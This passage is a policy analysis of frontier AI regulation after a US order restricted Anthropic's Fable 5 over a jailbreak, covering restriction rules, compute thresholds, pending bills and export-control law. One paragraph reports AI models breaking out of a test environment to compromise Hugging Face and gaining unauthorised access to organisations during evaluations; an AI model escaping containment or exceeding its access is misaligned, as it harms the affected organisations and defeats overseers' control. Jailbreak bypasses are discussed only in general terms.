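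- Capability rule: restrict any model above a set level of ability, whatever its safeguards. For this example, the level is Mythos's ability to chain flaws into a working attack on its own.

The table applies them to Fable 5 and the eight models in Anthropic's comparison.

| Model | Any jailbreak | Marginal risk | Universal jailbreak | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Restrict | Restrict if Sacks is right, allow if Anthropic is | Allow | Restrict |
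| GPT-5.5 | Restrict | Allow on present evidence | Restrict if it counts as highly capable | Allow |
| Kimi K2.7 | Restrict | Allow on present evidence | Restrict if it counts as highly capable | Allow |
| Five older Claude models and GPT-5.4 | Almost certainly restrict | Allow on present evidence | Depends on the level chosen and on further tests | Allow |

Anthropic's warning about a halt to all releases is based on the any-jailbreak rule. Under that rule the warning is fair, because probably no developer's safeguards stop every jailbreak, and users of an open-weight model such as Kimi K2.7 can remove the safeguards altogether.

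If a regulator narrowed the rule to count only the bypass that Amazon found, Fable 5 would be taken off the market because its safeguard was imperfect, while models that did the same work on request would stay. Anthropic says other public models found the same flaws without any bypass, because they had no safeguard to stop them. Anthropic could also have complied with the narrower rule by removing Fable 5's safeguard.

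Under the marginal-risk rule, whether Fable 5 should be restricted depends on which side is right about the disputed facts. There is little evidence about the other models. Nobody has published a comparison showing whether AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5, for example, gave attackers anything new.

The universal-jailbreak rule is the most awkward for the government because it probably covers GPT-5.5, which officials did not restrict, but not Fable 5, at least on Anthropic's definition. The Frontier Model Forum writes that a version of GPT-5.5 solved a complex simulated network built by AISI, so the model can reasonably be counted as highly capable. OpenAI may have fixed the vulnerability that AISI found in April, and if so, the rule would no longer cover GPT-5.5.

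The capability rule fits the order of 12 June best. It covers both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it explains why officials restricted nothing else. It can't, however, explain why the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, since the new classifier changed what Fable 5 would answer but not its underlying ability. Perhaps officials were using a mixed rule, in which they scrutinized highly capable models and then decided whether each could stay on the market based on the quality of its safeguards.

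The government's later vetting plans would similarly cover only the top products of US developers, according to a Politico report cited in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, and the White House does not intend to publish the details. Kimi K2.7 would not be vetted because its developer is Chinese.

Anthropic's consistency argument therefore works only against the any-jailbreak rule. Officials were probably not relying on that rule, so the argument against the government is weaker than it first appears.

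### Danger that rises in small steps

The marginal-risk rule looks the most sensible of the four because it depends on whether a restriction would take anything away from an attacker. Its weakness becomes apparent only over a series of releases.

Suppose a hypothetical regulator blocks a model only if it raises total risk by more than 10 points over the models already available. If each new model raises risk by 8 points, ten releases raise it by 80 and the regulator blocks none of them. More generally, if the limit is *t*, *n* releases can raise risk by as much as *n* × *t* without any of them breaking the rule.

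Real progress may well be gradual. The Frontier Model Forum says that the impressive cyber performance of models such as Mythos and GPT-5.5 does not reflect a sudden jump in ability. Competition makes the problem worse, because each company's release becomes part of the baseline for its rivals' models. Anthropic defended Fable 5 by pointing to GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, and OpenAI could defend its next model by pointing to Fable 5.

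The severity scales have the same weakness built in. Anthropic's baseline moves over time, which it illustrates with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have scored as severe, but the same output would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

In that example the lower score is reasonable because defenders have caught up. But a baseline can also move because another company has released an equally dangerous model. The score also falls to zero in that case, even though attackers have more tools and defenders are no better off. A scale that treats the two cases alike will therefore show severity falling when the danger has grown.

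### A fixed baseline or a capability line

One remedy is a fixed baseline. A regulator could compare every new model with the tools that existed on a chosen date, or with no AI at all, so that small increases add up. Someone would have to choose that baseline, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes the choice as an open question on which the industry might benefit from a common approach.

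Any fixed baseline date also becomes outdated. A model that can find Log4Shell will always look dangerous compared with the tools of 2021, even though the flaw is now routine to detect. After a few years, nearly every new model would fail the comparison, including weak ones that add nothing to what people can freely download. The regulator would have to update the baseline for better defences without also updating it for more dangerous models, and so would have to judge which changes made people safer.

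The other remedy is an absolute threshold, which restricts any model that can do a specified dangerous thing, regardless of what competing models can do. Companies already use thresholds of this kind internally. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum has published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk and sets capability levels at which the developer must add safeguards. But the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that setting and evaluating such thresholds can be hard.

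A legal threshold based on capability is hard to set partly because capability is hard to measure. Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws on its own. CyBench now can't show how much better the next model is, so a threshold tied to it would soon be useless. A threshold that ignores safeguards also removes developers' incentive to build good ones, because it would treat Fable 5, whose safeguards FAR.AI could not break, the same as an equally capable model with none.

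A regulator would also have to decide what to do when many models cross the line. In July, Kahn expected that within months some open model would match Mythos's ability to chain flaws. The regulator could raise the line each time that happened, but this would bring back the moving baseline.

Marginal risk still matters under either remedy, because it measures how much of the absolute risk would go away if a regulator restricted one model. If ten models can all help with the same attack, removing the danger would mean restricting all ten, including any that people have already downloaded, such as Kimi K2.7.

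## Should the line cover all frontier models?

The June order bound only Anthropic. A law covering all frontier models would also bind its competitors, but people who call for such a law can mean very different things. The mildest version would require developers to publish their safety plans and admit auditors. Stricter versions would require them to submit to tests, let the government block a release, or forbid them to train new models. Most measures now in force or before Congress combine two or more of these.

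### Disclosure and audits

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation but cannot use the act to stop a release. Anthropic backed SB 53 and similar transparency bills in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315), according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

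A company can satisfy a disclosure law without changing much. The blogger thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping another as its real policy. The post also doubts that anyone could write a reporting duty that a reluctant company would find hard to game.

Auditors are the usual remedy. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July, also starts at 10^26 operations. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes duties that rise with the size of the developer. Large developers would publish a framework, and the very largest would also hire outside verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department. Verifiers who only check whether a company follows its own framework will pass a company with a weak one, so the value of the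 audits depends heavily on the minimum requirements that the bill tells the department to set.

### Mandatory testing

Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems. Under the text on congress.wiki, nobody could deploy such a system commercially without meeting the developer's duties to take part in the testing programme and hand over information, including details of how the developer trained the model. A violation would cost at least $1 million a day. The clause doesn't require a good result, so a developer whose model did badly could still release it, though officials would know how it had performed. Hawley introduced the bill in September 2025, and Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no action after its referral to committee that month.

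The European Union already requires some developers to test their models. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if the developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission, run its own tests (including simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer doesn't need permission to release the model.

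### A power to block a release

Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. So the EU has a general power to do what Washington did to Fable 5, although the Commission would act under a published statute that gives the developer procedural rights.

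In September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating an American equivalent. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report based on unnamed aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most capable models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The senators had not agreed on who would run the safety tests or how much power the government should have, and they published no text.

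The FRONTIER Act contains a narrower power. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Fable 5 probably would not have met that standard in June. It clearly would not have on Anthropic's account of the jailbreak, and even David Sacks did not describe an imminent catastrophe. The Senate draft's looser word, "unsafe", might have covered it.

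### A pause and a ban

The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538), which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would temporarily pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence.

The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one, until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would then submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a model to the public.

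The permanent ban depends on how the bill defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's own summary of the bill, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. That is a much lower bar than outperforming people at nearly everything, and some existing models arguably meet it. According to Roll Call, the bill would also ban "precursor" abilities, such as helping to design biological weapons, deceiving people or modifying the system's own functions.

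People who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a court action forcing it to dissolve, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

If the pause had begun on 12 June, Fable 5, the model at the centre of the June dispute, could have stayed on the market because Anthropic had released it three days earlier. But Anthropic could not have retrained it to resist the jailbreak, because retraining is a modification. The sponsors could fix this with an exception for safety repairs.

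| Law or bill | What it covers | Strongest power over a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | More than 10^26 operations, with the main duties above $500 million in revenue | None, only fines for breaking the rules | In force |
| AI Act, systemic-risk tier (EU) | Presumed above 10^25 operations | The Commission can require restriction, withdrawal or recall | In force |
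| S. 2938 (Hawley) | Advanced systems, by training compute | No deployment without taking part in federal testing | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations, with duties rising by company size | Emergency suspension for imminent catastrophic risk | Trahan is revising it |
| Senate draft | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Block on release, which a company can challenge in court | No published text |
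| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | At least 10^25 operations for the pause, capability for the ban | No training, fine-tuning or new releases during the pause | In committee |

### What the executive order rules out

By contrast, President Trump's order of 2 June, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Some officials had earlier described the plan as an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

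The clause limits only what its own section authorises, though people often read it as a promise that there will be no licensing. A later section preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to require Anthropic to get a licence. Congress could also pass a licensing law regardless of the order.

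The order relies on its voluntary scheme of up to 30 days' early access for the government rather than on licensing. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models", and developers can ask whether a model qualifies.

A voluntary review can still delay a release. OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol as a limited preview before opening it to the public on 9 July, and complained that summer that the government's reviews were unsustainable. No known order forced OpenAI to wait, and it isn't clear whether officials privately asked it to. Companies had just seen the government remove a competitor's product from the market, so they had reason to take even an informal request seriously.

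### Who counts as a frontier developer?

Lawmakers define frontier models by training compute, company size, tested capability or some combination. Compute is popular because a developer can calculate it before training starts, and models trained with more compute tend to be more capable.

A 10^25 threshold is ten trillion trillion operations. There is a standard rule of thumb for estimating the total for a language model:

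operations ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens of training text)

A token is a word or part of a word. The six stands for roughly two operations per weight to predict each token and four to learn from the error. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, with 405 billion weights on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the European threshold. DeepSeek's V3, released five months later, has more weights in total but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

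6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

DeepSeek therefore used less than a tenth of Meta's computation, yet it reported results as good as or better than Llama's on most standard tests. A line at 10^25 covers the Llama model but not the DeepSeek one, and a line at 10^26 covers neither.

The lower line also covers many models that are no longer frontier. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025, and developers have released more since. Read literally, the Sanders and Casar pause would stop people from fine-tuning the 2024 Llama model unless the new department raised the line.

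An annual adjustment only partly solves this. Developers use more computation for their best models each year, which is a reason to raise the threshold, but they also need less computation to reach any given ability, which is a reason to lower it. A single number can't follow both trends. Developers can also get more from a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, or by distillation, and a count of the original training run may include neither. In Anthropic's comparison, its small, cheap Haiku 4.5 reproduced the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5, so a compute line between them would have made no difference to that attack.

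A company-size threshold is meant to keep the burden off small firms. According to The Decoder, the framework Anthropic published in June would cover a developer only if it trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. Suppose a start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $400 million research budget trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. The EU would presume that the model poses systemic risk, but Anthropic's framework would not cover the company. That may be fair to the start-up, but the developer's revenue doesn't affect how much harm an attacker could do with the model.

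Tested capability is the closest measure of the danger, but it is the hardest for a company to plan around, because nobody knows whether a model is over the line until someone has tested it. The classified threshold in Trump's order makes planning even harder, since officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

Compute and capability thresholds work better together than alone. A compute threshold, set low enough to include efficient models, can determine which developers must submit to testing, and the test results can determine whether the government may restrict a model. If the compute threshold is too low, the developer of a harmless model must have it tested but can still sell it. Anthropic's framework would move in this direction by requiring a review of the criteria at least once a year and eventually replacing compute thresholds with capability ones.

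### The case for a general rule

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic gave no reason for the restriction and allowed the company no time to respond. Under a general law, every developer would know in advance what could lead to a restriction, and OpenAI and Google would face the same test as Anthropic. If the law also required officials to give reasons and let courts check their decisions against that test, a president would find it harder, though not impossible, to use the power against a company he disliked.

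Competition is another reason to cover all frontier models, because a company that holds back on its own loses customers to those that don't. Sen. Sanders's office points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all once promised to stop or pause if their safeguards couldn't keep up with their models, and argues that none has taken meaningful steps to back up that promise. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses a critic's complaints about Anthropic, including that it revised its safety policy to drop unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei welcomes voluntary pledges but argues that one company breaking its word is enough to put the public at risk, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

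Amodei has asked for steadily more regulation this year. In June he said that Trump's executive order should go further and make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must slow down so that work on safety can keep up. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed with an outline for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out its five principles, which would apply to companies building models at or near the frontier:

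1. Developers would assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as when they release it. They would have to disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or outside testers it has approved, would test the models and audit the companies. Officials could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, following a clear procedure.
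3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees.
4. A developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Regulators could extend the wait.
5. Officials could block a model that reached a given level of capability without meeting the safety and security standards for that level.

The fourth principle is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems with little or no human involvement. The wait would give researchers time to study each model before it helped build the next.

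Amodei considered capping the computing power companies may use for AI research as another way to slow the industry. ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026) reports that he prefers the fifth principle because it gives developers a direct incentive to improve safety. Better safeguards would let a developer proceed under that principle but gain it nothing under a cap.

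Anthropic has started following parts of the outline. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as intended). It is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones, but the shortest wait he wants the law to impose is 60 days. He can reasonably say that a company can't wait that long while its competitors don't, but the gap also shows that we should expect little from voluntary restraint.

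A law like this would make a repeat of June less likely but would not rule it out. The Commerce Department could still send an export letter to a single company unless Congress also limited that power. Officials would also still have to decide what counts as an unacceptable risk, and Sacks and Anthropic would probably have disagreed about that as sharply as they did about the jailbreak.

### Would it slow developers down too much?

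Before the June order, officials planning the voluntary scheme considered a longer review period, and industry representatives argued that it would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Trump makes a broader version of this argument, warning that strict rules would let China catch up.

Delays do harm, including to people who would use a better model to repair their software. But companies already face delays without a general rule, as the order on Fable 5 showed, and they can plan for a 30-day review much more easily than for a sudden order.

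Amodei answers the point about China by asking for tighter controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and remote access to data centres, so that American companies can be more careful. His answer depends on how well those controls work, and it suits Anthropic, which would rather have its foreign competitors restricted than itself. His fourth principle would restrict a developer less than the length of the wait suggests, because the company could still sell a new model during that time and would only have to avoid using it for research on its successors.

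### Would the largest companies control the rules?

Regulation can protect established companies from competitors that can't afford the paperwork. The size thresholds partly prevent this, because a company with less than $500 million in revenue is exempt from the main duties of SB 53.

There is more evidence of a different kind of capture, in which large companies agree to be regulated and then write weak rules. In October, Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote on X that this was the only federal bill Anthropic had so far used its influence to support. Common Dreams, which reproduces his post, reports that the draft would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's ability to block dangerous models unless they posed imminent catastrophic harm. thezvi describes the draft as a variation on the FRONTIER Act that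 is stronger in some places, weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing.

The outline Amodei published a month later is much stronger than that draft. It would let officials block a model over an "unacceptable" risk and make federal law a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Bullock agrees with many of its proposals but predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong bills in practice. He suggests a fair test, which is to write the bill the outline describes and ask Anthropic whether it supports it.

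Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, raise the further worry that regulators can't reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so companies would carry on taking risks "with a stamp of approval". Amodei's position on liability partly answers this. He wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care even if they have followed every rule, so regulatory approval would not protect them in court. Liability helps with damage a court can put a price on, but much less with a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company responsible.

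### Should the law govern uses instead of models?

Some people, including Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, think the law should regulate what people do with AI rather than the models themselves. Breaking into a hospital's computers is already a crime, with or without AI. A use-based law doesn't need a definition of "frontier", doesn't become outdated when small models improve, and doesn't burden the many people who use the same model for ordinary work.

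Trump's executive order takes this approach to crime. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers, under existing statutes.

Prosecuting people who misuse models, though, requires a defendant and happens after the damage. Many attackers work from countries that won't extradite them. A harder problem is that a law aimed at users would have left prosecutors with nobody to charge in this year's incidents, because no customer had misused anything. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during evaluations.

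A use-based approach could deal with that by holding the developer responsible. Crowell & Moring describe two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let people sue developers and operators over hacking by AI agents. But making developers liable for what their models do during testing also regulates the models themselves, through the courts, and it works only if the developer can pay for the harm. Use-based law is the better tool for ordinary crime, but it is a poor substitute for testing when the worst outcome is large and irreversible.

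### Is slowing down enough?

Other critics think Amodei's proposal is too weak. Casar and Sanders responded to his November essay by calling again for their ban, and Sanders compared slowing down to easing off the accelerator while driving towards a cliff. Andrew Yoon, of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, said Amodei's waiting periods would let the industry get "dangerously close to the line" of full self-improvement and would not stop progress from speeding up dramatically.

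Yoon has a point. If each new model shortens the research needed for the next one, a fixed wait slows the cycle without capping how much each model improves on the last. Under Amodei's outline, regulators could extend the wait, but they would have to notice the danger in time.

Amodei replies that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build the technology first, its benefits are large, and he believes that developers can build it safely. The first reason is an argument against the US pausing alone, not against a pause that includes China, and thezvi asks him to state plainly whether he would support a pause that includes China. Casar acknowledged in September that some people oppose a domestic pause without an international agreement, and the bill would direct the new department to seek such an agreement with the State Department's help. But the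 American pause would not depend on other countries agreeing.

The pause could also last far longer or end far sooner than its sponsors intend. It would end when the new department was fully staffed and had issued its rules. A president who wanted to prolong it could therefore leave posts empty, and one who disliked it could fill them quickly and issue weak rules.

Westover and Sheffield's doubts about measuring danger also apply to the permanent ban. Officials would have to decide whether a system could match human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is at least as hard as deciding whether it could carry out a particular cyberattack. The pause avoids this problem by using a compute line, but that line would miss an efficient model like DeepSeek's V3. The Alliance for Secure AI, which shares the sponsors' fears, praised them for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for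 "a more measured approach".

### The bills since the November elections

The Senate negotiations had stalled before the vote. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the election.

Democrats then won both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The pending bills expire with the old Congress in January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without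 him.

The change to state law matters because the original bill would have overridden much of what states have done or tried to do. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the original bill would bar states from imposing their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Those duties were the core of a Utah bill that used the same 10^26 threshold. The Utah bill failed this year after the White House told a Republican leader in the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.

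Lawmakers had not agreed by 4 December on which ideas to put in a final bill or whether it should override state laws, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A September poll by AP and NORC found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Some Republicans are open to a deal, and Cruz told reporters in November that he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

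The Democrats can't pass a law over Trump's objections by themselves. They are four votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. So any frontier law passed in the next two years will probably need Trump's signature. He has resisted mandatory rules, but in September he and the chief executives of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord that includes internal and external safety audits. Audits, incident reports and a narrow emergency power are therefore much more likely to become law than a pause.

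## Can model weights, or the use of a model, be controlled as an export?

Without a law on frontier models, the US government used export law in June to take a model off the market. Congress designed that law for goods, software and technical information that pass from one person or country to another. Rozenshtein explains that a government could try to control a model's weights, any access to the running model, or the content of particular answers. The legal case for control is strongest for the weights, but ordinary users of a hosted model never receive them.

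### Weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which define an export broadly. Under *§ 734.13 Export*, a company exports an item by sending it out of the United States "in any manner". Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country also counts as an export. A weights file fits this definition well. A developer exports the file by sending it to a customer in Dubai, or by copying it to a data centre in Tokyo to give Japanese users faster answers.

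A hosted model's weights stay on the provider's servers, so a rule about transferring weights would not have stopped anyone from using Amazon's bypass on Fable 5.

The rule would affect the developer's own foreign staff. If Anthropic lets a French engineer in San Francisco work directly with the weights, it may be making a deemed export to France. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government, and would over time make foreign talent much harder to recruit. Lutnick apparently saw the difficulty, because his letter of 26 June let Anthropic's foreign employees work on Mythos 5 again.

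There is also some doubt about what kind of item weights are. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code (the form of a program that people write and read) but excludes object code (the form a computer runs). People can't read weights the way programmers read source code, so a developer could argue that weights are closer to object code. In that case, sending them abroad would still be an export, but letting a foreign employee use them in California would not. The Biden administration classed weights as technology in its 2025 rule, and Harvard Law Review's essay on the June order also says that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology.

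### Access to a running model

Access counts as a deemed export only if the provider "releases" technology or source code to the user. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, this happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology or code, or when someone passes it on in speech or writing. Fable 5 customers did not see the model's weights, architecture or code.

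BIS narrowed the idea of a release further in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). According to the Harvard essay, the agency explained then that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release. The essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a prompt and its reply as a release of the model.

The regulations do require authorisation for giving someone a password or similar information if that causes a release. An engineer's password for the server that stores the weights could cause a release, but a customer's login only lets the customer ask questions, so the rule doesn't help the government much in controlling the use of a model.

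BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing also counts against the government. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that companies across the industry relied on and that were still on the BIS website in June. WilmerHale quotes the agency's reasoning that a company providing computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

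BIS could change its advice, and a frontier model differs from the cloud services it had in mind. A company that rents a server usually brings its own program and know-how, whereas a user of Mythos 5 could get a working attack they didn't know how to write. Reddie describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". That is a good reason for Congress to regulate access, but it doesn't make access a release under the existing definition.

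Some lawyers are more sympathetic to the government. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export attorney Dilyn Loveless argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of capability they are meant to govern. On this view, officials were right to stop the deemed export at once and settle the technical merits later. Loveless calls the government's case persuasive but doesn't explain how answering a prompt releases the model, which is the step the government's critics dispute.

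The government might argue that access to a model amounts to release in practice, because users can extract the model's abilities by distillation. The Harvard essay counters that the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled person can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. It is therefore hard to see why the possibility of laborious extraction should make access to a chatbot count as release.

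### Individual answers

Rozenshtein suggests a theory that avoids the problem of release. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a model tells a foreign user how to build such an item, the answer may itself be technology, and the provider has plainly released it by sending it to the user.

Cyberattack tools are the obvious example. US controls already cover technology for developing "intrusion software", meaning software that gets past a computer's defences to extract data or run an attacker's instructions. They exempt technology shared to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks, because security researchers in different countries need to share it quickly. A model's answer that helped a criminal build a new intrusion tool might need a licence, while a similar answer that helped a company report and repair a flaw might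 not. Amazon's researchers obtained a proof of concept, which could serve either purpose.

The Harvard essay argues that Lutnick did not use this theory. He imposed a licence requirement on the two models themselves, without mentioning individual answers or naming any controlled items that the answers would help someone build. He also restricted access before the models had produced those answers, and potential access does not count as a release.

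This reply is convincing for the June letter, but BIS could still use the theory to support a narrower rule. The rule could name the controlled items and require a licence for answers that help foreign users develop them. Anthropic would then have to sort answers as its models produced them. Its classifiers already do something similar, though imperfectly.

Even a narrow rule would have a large gap, because the regulations don't cover information that is already public. If a model repeats a published description of an exploit, its answer probably isn't controlled, however useful it is to an attacker, though an answer describing a new exploit could be.

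Rozenshtein also says the government might defend a ban on all access by arguing that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably stop the controlled answers, so cutting off the model was the only way to prevent them. The strength of that defence depends on how bad the bypass was, which the two sides never settled.

### The legal grounds for the June letter

One of the two provisions Lutnick cited, the military-intelligence regulation (15 C.F.R. § 744.22), allows the Bureau of Industry and Security to send an "is informed" letter when it sees an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in a listed country. The list includes China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia and Venezuela, as well as countries under the strictest US embargoes.

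The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers almost every item in the United States, including items on no control list. Lutnick could therefore use this power without showing that Fable 5 was on one. He still needed both an export to license and a connection to military intelligence in one of those countries.

Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities gave officials some factual basis for the intelligence risk. But the firm knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. The government could reply that Fable 5 was open to the public, so a Chinese intelligence officer could sign up by posing as a Canadian. That argument is fair for Fable 5, but much weaker for Mythos 5, whose users Anthropic had chosen, and weaker still for foreign employees whom Anthropic could identify.

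The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. These controls can include informing a person that they need a licence, which is roughly what Lutnick's letter did. But the provision applies to technology that the government has first identified through an interagency process with public comment. In their letter to Lutnick, published by Rep. Liccardo's office, the four House members asked whether he had followed the required process and, if not, what entitled him to skip it. The head of BIS later confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review. Unless officials had identified the technology earlier, this provision looks like a weak legal basis for the order.

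Mayer Brown raises another problem with the definition of technology. The statute covers information "necessary" ("required" in the regulations) to develop, produce or use some other item, but Lutnick's letter did not say which item Fable 5 was necessary for. The regulatory definition does include the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, and the word did not refer to AI.

Anthropic might also have claimed the exception for published material. The Harvard essay calls this "a plausible out", since the exception covers widely disseminated software and millions of people could use Fable 5. The argument would be hard to win if the controlled item is the weights, because Anthropic had kept them secret. It is stronger if the government insists that using the model releases it, since Anthropic would then have been releasing Fable 5 to almost anyone who signed up. The argument wouldn't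 work for Mythos 5, which was never open to the public.

According to the essay, other laws would have served the government no better. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, under an emergency-powers statute that applies to many kinds of transaction besides exports. But to protect the free exchange of ideas, that statute bars the president from restricting "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify. A separate emergency order on communications technology was designed for imports from foreign adversaries.

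If BIS wanted a firmer legal basis, it could publish a temporary control. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, the category BIS uses for items it has not finished classifying. Developers would at least learn which technical features concerned the government. But the category would not settle whether access to a model is an export, so it would work better for weights than for a chatbot.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

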